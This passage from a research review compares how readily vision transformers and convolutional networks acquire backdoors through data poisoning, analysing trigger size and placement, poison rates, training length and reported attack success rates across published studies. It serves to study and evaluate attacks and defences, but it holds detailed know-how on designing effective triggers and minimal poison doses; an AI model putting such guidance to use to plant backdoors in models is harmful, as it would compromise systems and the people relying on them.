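If whole tokens matter, the same trigger should work differently on transformers with different token sizes. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) may have come across this effect in *Backdoor Vectors* while studying model merging, which averages the weights of several networks fine-tuned from one pretrained network. They merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, cutting the backdoored model's contribution to a tenth. The ASR after merging therefore measures how well the backdoor survives dilution rather than how easily a network learns it.

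The experiments used three image encoders from CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with text. Two were transformers, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, and the third, ConvNeXt, was convolutional. The trigger was always a 22-pixel square in the bottom right corner, covering about 1% of the picture. It fits inside one of ViT-B/32's tokens, which are 32 pixels wide, but is too big for one of ViT-L/14's, which are 14 pixels wide.

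Pawlak and colleagues tried BadNets, which uses a fixed pattern as its trigger, and BadMerging, which uses a trigger that the attacker optimises against the pretrained network. To strengthen each attack, they compared the weights of a backdoored model with those of several clean models, added up the differences, and kept only the changes that went in the same direction in every comparison. The table shows the ASR after merging, averaged over five target classes. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

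| Attack | Dataset | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| BadNets | ImageNet100 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| BadNets, strengthened | CIFAR-100 | 12.2% | 17.1% | 100.0% |
| BadNets, strengthened | ImageNet100 | 29.5% | 81.9% | 99.5% |
| BadMerging | CIFAR-100 | 27.3% | 0.1% | 11.0% |
| BadMerging | ImageNet100 | 84.0% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| BadMerging, strengthened | CIFAR-100 | 97.2% | 32.2% | 100.0% |
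| BadMerging, strengthened | ImageNet100 | 100.0% | 94.1% | 100.0% |

ViT-L/14 is far more robust to the BadMerging attack than ViT-B/32. Pawlak and colleagues suspect token size is the main reason. The trigger extends beyond one 14-pixel token, and they think it is hard to optimise a strong pattern small enough to fit inside one.

Model scale is a rival explanation. ViT-L/14 has twice as many blocks as ViT-B/32 and about three and a half times as many weights. A larger network might learn the trigger with smaller changes to each weight, and a tenth of a smaller change could be easier to lose in the average. The two transformers differ in both token size and scale, so this comparison can't separate the explanations. A comparison between networks of equal size with different token sizes, such as ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, would separate them.

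Some of the evidence counts against token size as the explanation. With the strengthened BadNets attack the order reverses, and the ASR on ImageNet100 is 81.9% on ViT-L/14 and 29.5% on ViT-B/32. Yet crossing token boundaries ought to weaken a fixed pattern as well. The geometry also fits the explanation poorly. If the 22-pixel square sits flush in the corner, it fills the last 14-pixel token and overlaps three others, almost the same arrangement as the 24-pixel square on 16-pixel tokens that worked so well on DeiT-T. Small triggers can be strong too. Yuan and colleagues optimised a 4-by-4 trigger in the middle of a token that reached 99.9% on DeiT-T, although without any merging.

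Scale alone doesn't predict the reversal either. The type of trigger may explain more of it. Pawlak and colleagues show that BadMerging's optimised triggers exploit weaknesses already present in the pretrained network and can work even when every merged model is clean, whereas the fixed BadNets pattern has no effect without a backdoored model. A high attack success rate for BadMerging therefore partly reflects how easily an attacker can find such a weakness in a given network.

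The order of the transformers and ConvNeXt also reverses between attacks. Plain BadMerging on ImageNet100 succeeds much more often on ViT-B/32 than on ConvNeXt (84.0% against 4.0%), whereas strengthened BadNets succeeds much more often on ConvNeXt (99.5% against 29.5%). The trigger has the same size and position in both cases, so the order depends on how the attacker makes the pattern and plants the backdoor.

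### What enlarging small images does to a trigger

Trigger size needs particular care with CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Researchers usually enlarge them sevenfold in each direction for a ViT pretrained on 224-pixel images. If the attacker adds the trigger before the enlargement, a 3-by-3-pixel BadNets square becomes 21 by 21 pixels, larger than a 16-by-16-pixel token.

The enlarged trigger will not line up with the tokens, however. The edges of the enlarged pixels fall on multiples of 7 and those of the tokens on multiples of 16, and within a 224-pixel image these coincide only at 0, 112 and 224. No square less than 16 original pixels wide can therefore be aligned with the tokens, but it can still fill one, depending on where it starts. A 3-by-3 square flush with the bottom right corner fills the last token and overlaps three more. If the square is moved one original pixel in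 from both edges, it fills none and covers between about a third and just over half of each of four tokens. The results of Yuan and colleagues suggest that this shift could lower the attack's success rate on a transformer by a few points. With 14-pixel tokens the problem mostly disappears, because each token is exactly two original pixels wide.

The trigger's final size depends on whether the attacker adds it before or after enlarging the picture. Deng and Zhou add their 4-by-4 square afterwards, so it covers a sixteenth of a token. If the square were added before the enlargement, it would end up 28 pixels wide, with the area of about three tokens. Two papers can therefore both report a 4-by-4 square on CIFAR-10 but use triggers that differ 49-fold in area.

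The order of adding the trigger and resizing the image also affects the comparison between architectures. If a study adds a 3-by-3-pixel trigger to the original 32-pixel images and then enlarges them only for the ViT, the trigger covers the same share of the image for both networks, but it is 3 pixels wide for the CNN and 21 for the ViT. If the study instead adds a 3-by-3-pixel trigger to each network's final input, the trigger covers about 0.9% of the CNN's image and less than 0.02% of the ViT's. Neither choice is wrong, but the two could easily produce different rankings.

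### Triggers altered after training

Yuan and colleagues kept each white square in the same position in training and testing. An attacker who relies on a sticker or a camera can't guarantee a fixed position. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) found that the attack success rate was sensitive to changes in both the trigger's location and its appearance at test time.

Deng and Zhou repeated the test on both CNNs and ViTs. They trained each network with a 4-by-4 white square in the bottom right corner of the image, then moved the square to every other position without retraining. On the ViTs, the trigger still worked well when it was at the same place inside another token, and moving it left the attack successful more often than on the CNNs. In a second test, they kept the square in place and varied its brightness from black to white. The ViTs had the higher ASR across the range,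 and even a black square often activated a backdoor trained with a white one. The results are presented as heat maps and curves, which clearly show the direction of the gap but not its exact size.

The ViTs show a regular pattern because a ViT converts every image patch into a vector with the same weights. A square that moves by exactly one patch therefore produces the same contents in a new place, and only the position information changes. The weakness of the CNNs is surprising, since their filters also use the same weights everywhere.

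Liu and colleagues measured the effect by averaging the ASR over many test positions. The average was about 10% for a small CNN on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, it was 5.0% with a 3-pixel trigger and 7.5% with a 9-pixel one. They also trained a ViT on ImageNet with an aligned trigger in the centre of the image. Its average was 79.8% when the trigger was a weak pattern added to the image and 99.3% when it was a strong pattern that replaced the pixels.

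The conditions favoured the ViT, which makes this difference less decisive than it looks. Liu and colleagues moved the ViT's trigger by whole tokens, which preserves its alignment with them, but moved the CNNs' triggers one pixel at a time. The ResNet-18 triggers were also smaller, 3 or 9 pixels wide compared with 16 for the ViT's, and had been in a corner during training. Corner positions also weakened the attack on the ViT. After training in the top left corner, the weak pattern worked well only in the same row and column of tokens, and after training in the centre it failed in the four corner tokens.

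Their own results for other attacks show that a ViT does not always respond to a moved trigger. On ViT-Base with ImageNet, a BadNets trigger of exactly one token had an ASR of 99.9% in its training position but averaged only 1.2% over all positions. BadViT's optimised trigger averaged 99.8% over all positions on the same network and dataset. A ViT's tolerance for a moved trigger therefore varies widely with the trigger's pattern, strength and training position. Measuring how far CNNs differ would require testing both architectures with triggers of the same relative size and training position, moved by the same distances.

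## The case that transformers are harder to backdoor when little data is poisoned

Yuan and colleagues found that a patch trigger failed on DeiT-T at a poison rate of 1% and succeeded at 2%. In some later experiments, vision transformers trained on lightly poisoned data also ended up with a weak backdoor or none. These results suggest that transformers need more poison than convolutional networks. But most of the failures come from experiments that included no convolutional network, and the largest gap between the two families comes from a trigger designed on a ResNet.

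### BackdoorBench and its vision transformers

BackdoorBench covers low poison rates more widely than any other study here. Wu and colleagues combined four datasets, four networks and five poison rates (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%). The networks are PreAct-ResNet18 (a ResNet with its layers in a different order), VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16 (the Base version of ViT with 16-pixel tokens). For each of the 80 combinations, they planned to test 12 attacks, alone and against 16 defences. That would give 15,360 pairs of attack and defence, but they report 11,492, so about a quarter are probably missing.

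Wu and colleagues specify in their supplement that the attacks are all-to-one, with class 0 as the target. The table shows three of the rates as numbers of images, along with the clean models' accuracy.

| Dataset | Classes | Images at 0.1% | At 1% | At 10% | Clean accuracy, PreAct-ResNet18 | Clean accuracy, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 93.7% | 96.6% |
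| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 71.0% | 84.6% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 39 | 392 | 3,921 | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 57.8% | 77.0% |

This grid could in principle settle whether ViTs need more poison, although ViT-B/16's 19-point lead on Tiny ImageNet suggests that it was pretrained. But in their article, Wu and colleagues plot ASR against poison rate only for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where ASR rises with the rate for most attacks. They also leave ViT-B/16 out of their comparison of architectures.

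Karayalçin and colleagues supply some of the missing information, having downloaded the benchmark's trained ViT-B/16 models to study backdoor directions. They used only models trained with 1%, 5% or 10% of the data poisoned, because attacks at lower rates had generally failed. Even at 1%, some models had an attack success rate of only about 40% to 70%.

Their summary of results roughly indicates how common such weak backdoors were. It excludes every model with an ASR below 90%, leaving 12 models for CIFAR-10 and eight for Tiny ImageNet. They list six attacks for CIFAR-10 and three for Tiny ImageNet, each at three rates. If every combination was available, a third of the CIFAR-10 models had an ASR below 90%, compared with only one of the nine Tiny ImageNet models. This is weak evidence that the dataset itself matters, because the mix of attacks also differs between the datasets.

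One attack, which adds a smooth, low-frequency pattern to the whole picture, failed on all the available ViTs, with an ASR always under 5%. Poisoning more data apparently didn't help, so the problem seems to be the trigger rather than the amount of poisoned data. Wu and colleagues explain that an optimisation procedure produces the pattern. If that procedure ran on a convolutional network, the pattern may not have suited a ViT.

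Karayalçin and colleagues found that ViT-B/16 often needs more than 1% poison on these datasets, but they tested no convolutional networks, so they didn't show that a ResNet would need less. Chance also matters more at low rates. Wu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which images to poison on PreAct-ResNet18 and found that the choice made a clear difference at 1% but little at 10%. An ASR of 50% at a 1% rate may therefore partly reflect which 500 images the attacker happened to pick.

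### Failures at 1% on ImageNet

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports the clearest failed attacks and an important exception. To test a defence, it fine-tuned three pretrained ViTs on ImageNet with BadNets triggers, at poisoning rates of 1% and 10%.

| Network | ASR at 1% (about 12,800 images) | ASR at 10% (about 128,000 images) | Clean accuracy at 1% → 10% |
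|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.19% | 97.9% | 71.2 → 71.1% |
| ViT-Small | 0.15% | 98.1% | 79.1 → 79.0% |
| ViT-Base | 97.0% | 97.3% | 81.9 → 81.6% |

With 1,000 classes, random guessing would give an ASR of 0.1%. ViT-Tiny and ViT-Small therefore learned almost nothing about the trigger from 12,800 examples, while ViT-Base was already close to its maximum ASR. The ViT-Tiny result is close to what Yuan and colleagues found for DeiT-T at the same poisoning rate.

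These results are also credible because nobody stood to gain from them. They come from work on defences, which can only be tested on backdoors that work, so a failed attack was just an inconvenience.

The ViT-Base result rules out the claim that tokens or self-attention alone make a network resistant to small doses. If they did, ViT-Base would have been resistant too, because all three networks have 16-pixel tokens and the same number of self-attention blocks. The networks differ in width (how many numbers represent each token) and in number of attention heads (3, 6 and 12).

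It's unclear why the wider network learned the trigger more easily. The same paper argues that simple, shallow networks learn backdoors first, and shows this with a two-layer branch attached to a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. That argument doesn't strictly apply to the three ViTs, which are equally deep, so it doesn't imply that the smallest should be the easiest to backdoor. Width itself may matter, or the pretrained weights may have differed in some other way. The experiment included no ResNet at 1%, so it's unknown whether a small convolutional network would have failed as well.

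The length of training may matter too. When Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned a DeiT-Small and a Swin on Tiny ImageNet with 10% of the training images (10,000) poisoned, they trained for five epochs with BadNets and 20 with WaNet to get high ASRs. A backdoor missing after one epoch might therefore appear after several more.

### A trigger designed on a ResNet

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, tested both families and report a much larger difference between them. Their attack is universal, meaning it plants a separate trigger for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At their lowest poisoning rate, 0.16%, each class gets two poisoned images.

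The triggers are faint noise patterns that cover the whole picture. A small network generates them all together, using a graph that links similar classes so that related triggers reinforce each other. The network's two objectives are to keep the change to the picture below a set level and to make the surrogate model, a ResNet-18 already trained on clean ImageNet, classify the altered picture as the target class.

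The table gives ASRs for this attack and, on ResNet-18, for an earlier universal attack called Univ. Univ uses more visible patterns but does not optimise them this way.

| Poison rate | Poisoned images per class | Univ on ResNet-18 | IU on ResNet-18 | IU on ResNet-50 | IU on ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 2 | 0.4% | 72.0% | 79.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.39% | 5 | 74.9% | 85.8% | 90.7% | 57.7% |
| 0.62% | 8 | 92.9% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 75.4% |

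(The abstract promises an ASR of up to 91.3% at rates as low as 0.16%. In the paper's tests of defences, 91.3% is the starting ASR at 0.62%.)

At two images per class, the ViT's ASR is 74 points below ResNet-50's. The gap shrinks to 33 points at five images and 18 at eight. We would expect this pattern if transformers needed more poisoned data and then largely caught up.

Lin and colleagues favour another explanation, based on the surrogate. They think a trigger made on a convolutional network transfers well to other convolutional networks but only partly to a ViT, because the two families represent images differently. The triggers push even a clean ResNet-18 towards the target classes. Another ResNet trained on the same photographs is likely to share some of that weakness, so the poisoned images only have to strengthen an existing tendency. The ViT probably has less of this tendency and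 has to learn more from the same two images.

The results for Univ support this reading. With two images per class, Univ's ASR on ResNet-18 was 0.4%, lower than IU's on the ViT. With five, it was 74.9%. So ASR also rises steeply in this range on a convolutional network when the trigger has not been tuned to a similar network. Changing the trigger on ResNet-18 moved the ASR at the lowest poisoning rate by 72 points, about as much as changing the architecture did.

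The ViT was also a poor classifier, with a clean accuracy of about 61%, compared with 70% for ResNet-18 and 75% for ResNet-50. Well-trained ViTs usually do better, and even the ViT-Tiny in the defence experiments had 71%. Lin and colleagues describe a single training recipe, with 90 epochs of stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold every 30 epochs. This is a conventional schedule for ResNets. If they also used it for the ViT, the network may have been undertrained, which could have made it slow to learn a trigger from two examples.

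The results therefore support only the narrower claim that an attacker who designs triggers on a ResNet needs more poison to backdoor a ViT. This is useful because real attackers often don't know which network the victim will train. A fair comparison of the two families would require repeating the experiment with triggers designed on a ViT, or with a fixed pattern that favours neither.

### Attacks that need very few images

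Some recent attacks reportedly work with far less poison. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) report an ASR of at least 90% at poison rates of 0.01% or lower, which is at most five images on CIFAR-10 or 128 on ImageNet. They also use a surrogate, this time to find a faint trigger that moves an image's internal features towards the centre of the target class. They then relabel a few images from the sparsely populated region between classes, where they argue that each wrong label shifts the classifier's decisions the most.

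Their claim covers six architectures as a group and does not rank transformers against convolutional networks, so it can't by itself refute the view that ViTs need more poison. It does suggest that the minimum dose depends heavily on the trigger. The choice of images may matter less than their theory implies. Wu and colleagues grouped poisoning the images closest to a class boundary with random choice as the better-performing strategies at 1%. However, they used ordinary triggers, which may not exploit the boundary in the same way.

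Deng and Zhou's one-pixel attack is closer to a direct counterexample because it targets ViTs. They designed the trigger using their map of the pixels ViTs respond to most strongly. They report that one epoch of training at an "extremely low poisoning rate" was enough for the attack to succeed on every validation image. If so, ViTs are not generally immune to small amounts of poisoned data, and BadNets fails at 1% partly because of its own limitations.

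Researchers who propose a new attack have a reason to present earlier ones as weak. Feng and colleagues list the lowest poison rate at which each earlier attack reaches an ASR of 90%, and give 7% for BadNets and Blended and 10% for WaNet. Other results make these figures look high. BadNets had an ASR of 97.0% on ViT-Base at 1% in the defence experiments, and a similar white square passed 90% on DeiT-T at 2%. Chen and colleagues, who introduced Blended, passed 90% at a rate below 0.01%. The datasets and networks differ, so these results don't strictly contradict the listed rates, but a minimum rate measured in one setting can't be assumed to hold in others.

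The same caution applies to papers that propose ViT-specific attacks and emphasize how poorly standard attacks do on transformers, such as the one by Gong and colleagues. A new attack looks better if the baseline attacks were run with too little poisoned data or too few epochs, so a low ASR for BadNets in such a paper is weaker evidence than the same ASR in a paper whose experiments required BadNets to succeed.

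### Rate, count and density

The strongest evidence against the view that ViTs need more poison is an experiment by Subramanya and colleagues, which found ViT-Base easier to backdoor than three convolutional networks at a poisoning rate of just 0.05%. That is a twentieth of the rate at which ViT-Tiny and ViT-Small learned nothing.

Comparing the rates directly is misleading, because a poison rate combines poorly with the number of classes. Suppose a training set has N images in K equal classes, and the attacker poisons a share r of them, all with the same target label. There are then rN poisoned images, while the target class has N/K genuine ones. Dividing the first by the second gives

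poisoned images per genuine image of the target class = rK

This ratio, the density within the class, doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it is 0.1 on CIFAR-10, 1 on CIFAR-100, 2 on Tiny ImageNet and 10 on ImageNet. The same rate can leave the target class mostly genuine or almost entirely fake. This may help explain why more of the ViT models fell short of 90% on CIFAR-10 than on Tiny ImageNet.

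GTSRB's classes also differ in size, which matters because BackdoorBench targets a small one, class 0. It holds less than 0.8% of the training images, or fewer than 314, so even at a poisoning rate of 1%, the 392 poisoned images outnumber the genuine ones.

ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, or about 1,280 per class, so the 600 poisoned images used by Subramanya and colleagues make up about a third of all the images labelled with the target class. The next table compares the main results for small amounts of poisoned data, with a convolutional network from the same experiment where there was one.

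| Study | Dataset | Poison rate | Poisoned images | Per genuine image of a target class | ASR on the transformer | ASR on a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanya and colleagues, BadNets | ImageNet | 0.05% | 600 | 0.5 | 69.6% (ViT-Base) | 52.4% (ResNet50) |
| Lin and colleagues, IU | ImageNet | 0.16% | 2,000 | 0.002 | 5.1% (ViT) | 79.4% (ResNet-50) |
| Yuan and colleagues, white square | ImageNet | 1% | 12,800 | 10 | 0.02% (DeiT-T) | none tested |
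| *Mitigating Backdoors*, BadNets | ImageNet | 1% | 12,800 | 10 | 0.15% (ViT-Small), 97.0% (ViT-Base) | none tested |
| Lee and colleagues, WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2,500 | 0.5 | 27.4% (DeiT-Tiny) | 94.5% (ResNet18) |

Rate, count and density each rank the rows differently, and none of them predicts the transformer's ASR. Lin and colleagues used three times the rate of Subramanya and colleagues, but spread the poisoned images over 1,000 target classes, so each class received a three-hundredth as many.

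The poisoning rate determines how often poisoned images appear during training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* gives a batch size of 64 images for ImageNet. With batches of that size, a poisoned image appears about once in 33 batches at the rate Subramanya and colleagues used. At a rate of 1%, there are on average two poisoned images in every three batches, and at 10% there are six or seven in each batch.

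Long gaps between poisoned images give the network time to forget what it learned from them. Wu and colleagues counted how often PreAct-ResNet18 classified a training image according to its given label in one epoch and differently in the next. This happened less often for images poisoned with Blended as the poisoning rate rose. They also found that poisoned images pull the weights in more consistent directions than clean images do, but that at a rate of 0.1%, or 50 images on CIFAR-10, there are too few to dominate the updates. Their explanation for weak learning at low rates comes from a convolutional network, so it doesn't depend on any property specific to transformers.

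The number of poisoned images determines how many different pictures the network sees with the trigger. More variety should help it learn to respond to the trigger regardless of the background. Wu and colleagues suspect that the random changes made to each picture during training can spoil a small BadNets square. When the trigger is cropped out of an image, the image still counts towards the poison rate, but the network can't learn the trigger from it.

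The share of poisoned images under the target label affects how strongly the model associates the trigger with that label. If a third of the images labelled "partridge" carry the trigger, as in Subramanya and colleagues' experiment, training strongly favours a final layer that treats the trigger as evidence for that class. Two poisoned images among 1,280 have very little of this effect.

Papers also define the poison rate differently. For clean-label attacks, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* sometimes gives the share of the target class instead of the share of the dataset, so a rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 means 500 images, or 1% of the training set. In its tests of poison rates, two such attacks, SIG and CL, had ASRs of only 48.2% and 1.8% at 10% of the target class, so it used 50% in its main experiments on convolutional networks. According to the same paper,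 WaNet's noise mode warps a further 20% of the training images, so a nominal 10% rate means that 30% of the images are altered. Some of the extra images train the network to ignore similar warps.

### Why 600 images can work where 12,800 fail

Density doesn't explain the conflict on ImageNet, because the attack with the denser poisoning failed. The attack on ViT-Small failed with ten poisoned images for every genuine one, while the attack on ViT-Base succeeded with one for every two. The most obvious difference is the network. Subramanya and colleagues tested ViT-Base, which was also easy to backdoor at 1% poisoning in the defence experiments. Every complete failure of a patch trigger on ImageNet in the table involves a Tiny or Small model.

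Counting only the poisoned images overstates how much more poison DeiT-T received, because the experiments also differed in the length and strength of training. Subramanya and colleagues trained their network for ten epochs, which exposed it to poisoned images 6,000 times. Yuan and colleagues trained DeiT-T for one epoch at a very low learning rate, which exposed it to poisoned images about 12,800 times, only about twice as often.

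The task was also easier. Subramanya and colleagues measured success on a single source class, whereas the trigger in an all-to-one attack has to override the evidence for 999 different classes. A weak association between the trigger and the target class might be enough for one source class but not for all 999.

These differences could reconcile the results, but they don't show that transformers generally need more poisoned data. In the table's only low-dose experiment that used the same patch trigger on both families, ViT-Base had the higher ASR. The two comparisons in which the transformer had a much lower ASR used invisible triggers. One of those triggers was made using a surrogate ResNet, and the other comparison used a Tiny model trained from scratch. At low doses, transformers may therefore be harder to backdoor with invisible triggers but not with patches. Testing this would require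 training a ResNet-50 and a ViT of similar accuracy, each with BadNets and WaNet at several poisoning rates between 0.05% and 2%.

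## The case that the two families are about equally vulnerable

When the attacker poisons a lot of data, most of the gaps between the architectures shrink to a few points. The main evidence comes from Doan and colleagues, who fine-tuned two transformers and three convolutional networks on the same poisoned datasets and concluded that ViTs are "at least as vulnerable" as convolutional networks. They first submitted the work in November 2021, when hardly anyone had tried to backdoor a ViT and it was unclear whether existing attacks worked on ViTs at all. Poisoning a lot of data is a reasonable way to answer that question, but it is less suited to ranking the two families.

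### Five networks with plenty of poison

Doan and colleagues tested ViT, DeiT, VGG11, ResNet18 and BiT, all of which they describe as pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They fine-tuned each model on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet after altering and relabelling less than 10% of the training images, or at most about 5,000, 3,900 and 10,000 images respectively. The table gives the attack success rates.

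| Trigger | Dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 98.47% | 97.82% | 96.95% | 97.17% | 97.09% |
| BadNets | GTSRB | 96.46% | 95.62% | 91.21% | 94.33% | 94.77% |
| BadNets | Tiny ImageNet | 98.02% | 95.77% | 88.57% | 96.16% | 96.94% |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 99.98% | 99.99% | 99.71% | 99.92% | 99.99% |
| WaNet | GTSRB | 99.74% | 98.27% | 99.48% | 99.74% | 99.98% |
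| WaNet | Tiny ImageNet | 99.99% | 98.53% | 99.21% | 99.98% | 99.99% |

WaNet succeeds at least 98% of the time in every test here, so its results barely distinguish the two families. In the low-dose experiments, Lee and colleagues found that it succeeded only 27.4% of the time on a Tiny DeiT trained from scratch. Since it almost always succeeds on a DeiT here, the DeiT design alone can't explain the Tiny model's resistance.

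BadNets gives slightly more evidence of a difference, and Doan and colleagues remark that it seems "even slightly more successful" on the transformers. ViT has the highest ASR on all three datasets, but DeiT's ASR on Tiny ImageNet (95.8%) is below those of ResNet18 (96.2%) and BiT (96.9%). Averaged over the datasets, the two transformers are 2.2 points ahead of the three convolutional networks, but the lead falls to about one point without VGG11.

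(The ResNet18 column appears only in the preprint. In Doan and colleagues' conference version of 2023, BiT is the only convolutional network ahead of DeiT on Tiny ImageNet.)

These ASRs probably include images that already belonged to the target class. When Doan and colleagues later filtered out the poison and retrained ViT, its ASR fell to 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. These figures match the target class's share of each test set (one in ten and one in 200). Doan and colleagues compare such figures to random guessing, but a network with 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 isn't guessing. Excluding the target-class images would widen the gap between ViT and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 only from 1.3 points to about 1.4.

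### BiT as a convolutional control

BiT is the most useful of the three convolutional networks here because, like ViT, it was designed for pretraining on very large datasets. BiT should behave like the transformers if they are easier to backdoor only because they usually get more pretraining, and like ResNet18 and VGG11 if convolution itself is protective.

Under BadNets, BiT, the convolutional network with the most suitable pretraining, is never more than 1.7 points below either transformer. Under WaNet, it equals or beats both on every dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, BiT is closer to ViT, about one point away, than to VGG11, an older convolutional network more than eight points away.

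This is only weak evidence for pretraining, however. ResNet18, a much smaller network, is within a point of BiT on all three datasets under BadNets. VGG11 is the outlier, and it differs from BiT in depth, age and its lack of shortcuts between layers. Still, BiT shows that a convolutional network can be about as easy to backdoor as a ViT under these conditions.

Wu and colleagues found much the same for ViT-Base in the supplement to the first version of BackdoorBench. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. Six attacks had ASRs between 92.6% and 99.8%. BadNets reached 94.1%, against 95.0% on their PreAct-ResNet18, and Blended reached 99.7%, against 99.9%. They added the BadNets square before enlarging the images, in the corner position where it fills one whole token, so the trigger's placement didn't protect the ViT. The comparison is imperfect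 because they trained the ResNet from scratch.

### What near-perfect attacks can show

An ASR close to 100% on both families shows that neither is immune. An attacker who can alter several thousand images of a small dataset can expect to succeed on any of these networks, so choosing one family over the other would be a poor defence. The result also shows that BadNets and WaNet face no hard limit on ViTs like the one BackdoorBench's low-frequency trigger seemed to meet.

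A comparison at a high dose of poison cannot show how much each network needed. Two networks may start to learn a trigger at very different doses and still look identical once both are far past that point. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect with two triggers on the same network, PreAct-ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10. With 50 poisoned images, Blended succeeded 56.1% of the time and BadNets 1.2%. With 5,000, the figures were 99.9% and 95.0%. The gap shrank from 55 points to five, so a study run only at the higher dose would have found the two triggers roughly equal.

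The same thing can happen when the networks differ. Wu and colleagues also varied the width of the BadNets square on two convolutional networks, keeping the poison rate at 10%:

| Width of the square on CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG-19 | VGG-19's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 64.6% | 76.4% | +11.8 points |
| 2 pixels | 90.2% | 93.8% | +3.5 points |
| 3 pixels | 95.0% | 95.8% | +0.7 points |
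| 4 pixels | 96.9% | 96.7% | −0.2 points |
| 5 pixels | 97.9% | 97.0% | −0.8 points |

VGG-19 is clearly the easier target when the trigger is a single white pixel, but very slightly the harder one when the trigger is a square five pixels wide. The order of the models when attacks nearly always succeed is therefore a poor guide to their order when attacks succeed less often. This makes ViT's small lead in the experiments of Doan and colleagues hard to interpret. Weaker attacks could reveal a much larger gap, but they could equally show the same small gap or reverse the order.

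Longer training also pushes attack success rates towards their maximum, because it gives a slow-learning network time to catch up. In their defence experiments, Doan and colleagues found that 50 epochs were enough to plant the backdoor, whereas Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned for a single epoch.

Easy settings like this are normal in the field. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet, and most evaluations relied on simple, visible patch triggers. Many side-by-side ASRs for transformers and convolutional networks are by-products of such papers, and one would expect them to be nearly equal whether or not the architectures differ in vulnerability.

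### Large differences among convolutional networks

Another argument for treating the families as equals doesn't depend on near-perfect attacks. If convolutional networks differ from one another in vulnerability as much as they differ from transformers, knowing a model's family is of little use to an attacker or a defender. BackdoorBench is the best source for this argument, although its analysis of architectures compares three convolutional networks and leaves out the ViT.

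Wu and colleagues tested PreAct-ResNet18, ConvNeXt-tiny and VGG19-BN (a VGG with normalisation layers) against five attacks. BadNets and Blended apply the same pattern to every image. The other three, which the researchers call dynamic, change the pixels differently for each image: WaNet warps the image, SSBA hides a faint pattern generated for it, and BppAttack reduces its number of colour levels.

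Blended had a similar ASR on all three networks. BadNets was strong on all three, especially VGG19-BN. With the dynamic triggers this reversed, and VGG19-BN was generally harder to backdoor than the other two. Subramanya and colleagues saw the same reversal with VGG16, even though they trained only a final layer on ImageNet. But VGG11 didn't fit the pattern. It had the lowest BadNets ASR on all three datasets that Doan and colleagues used, so even knowing that a network is a VGG isn't enough to predict how it will rank.

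To find out why VGG19-BN stood apart, Wu and colleagues introduced a measure called the backdoor activation ratio. Take a set of images of which half carry the trigger, and pass them through the trained network. For each neuron j in a layer, find the k images that activate it most, and call that set Tₖ(j). If P is the set of triggered images, the layer's score is

BAR = max over neurons j of |Tₖ(j) ∩ P| / k

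A ratio of 1 means that at least one neuron in the layer responds most strongly to triggered images alone. Wu and colleagues calculated the ratio for every layer of each network, using models trained at a 1% poison rate, and plotted it against depth. ASR tended to be higher when the area under the curve was larger. The curves for PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-tiny were fairly stable across attacks and datasets. The VGG19-BN curves varied widely, and for some attacks they stayed low even in the last layers.

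Their suggested explanation is the residual connection, or shortcut, which PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-tiny have and VGG19-BN does not. A shortcut could carry forward traces of a trigger that later layers would otherwise blur or discard. Every block of a ViT also has shortcuts, so if this explanation is right, the relevant contrast would be between VGG and nearly all later architectures, including transformers, rather than between convolutional networks and transformers.

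The evidence for this is thin, and Wu and colleagues call their observations preliminary. The explanation doesn't fit BadNets, which worked best on the network without shortcuts. The measure is also partly circular, since a network that assigns triggered images to one class must separate them from clean ones somewhere, and some of its neurons will usually reflect this. Chance can raise the score too. For a neuron that doesn't respond to the trigger, about half of the top k images will be triggered ones, but the score uses only the highest-scoring neuron in the layer. If k were 10 and a layer had 512 independent neurons of this kind, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one scored a perfect 1.

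EfficientNet-B3, a compact convolutional network, is a further difficulty, because it has residual connections and still resisted several attacks. In the 2022 version of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues trained five convolutional networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images (2,500) poisoned. BadNets, WaNet, SSBA and a clean-label attack all failed to plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3, while PreAct-ResNet18 was easy to backdoor. This difference is larger than most reported between transformers and convolutional networks. Part of it surely comes from poor training, since a network that has trouble learning the image classes may also have trouble learning a trigger. Wu and colleagues used the same basic training recipe for every network, and a clean EfficientNet-B3 reached only 64.7% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for PreAct-ResNet18.

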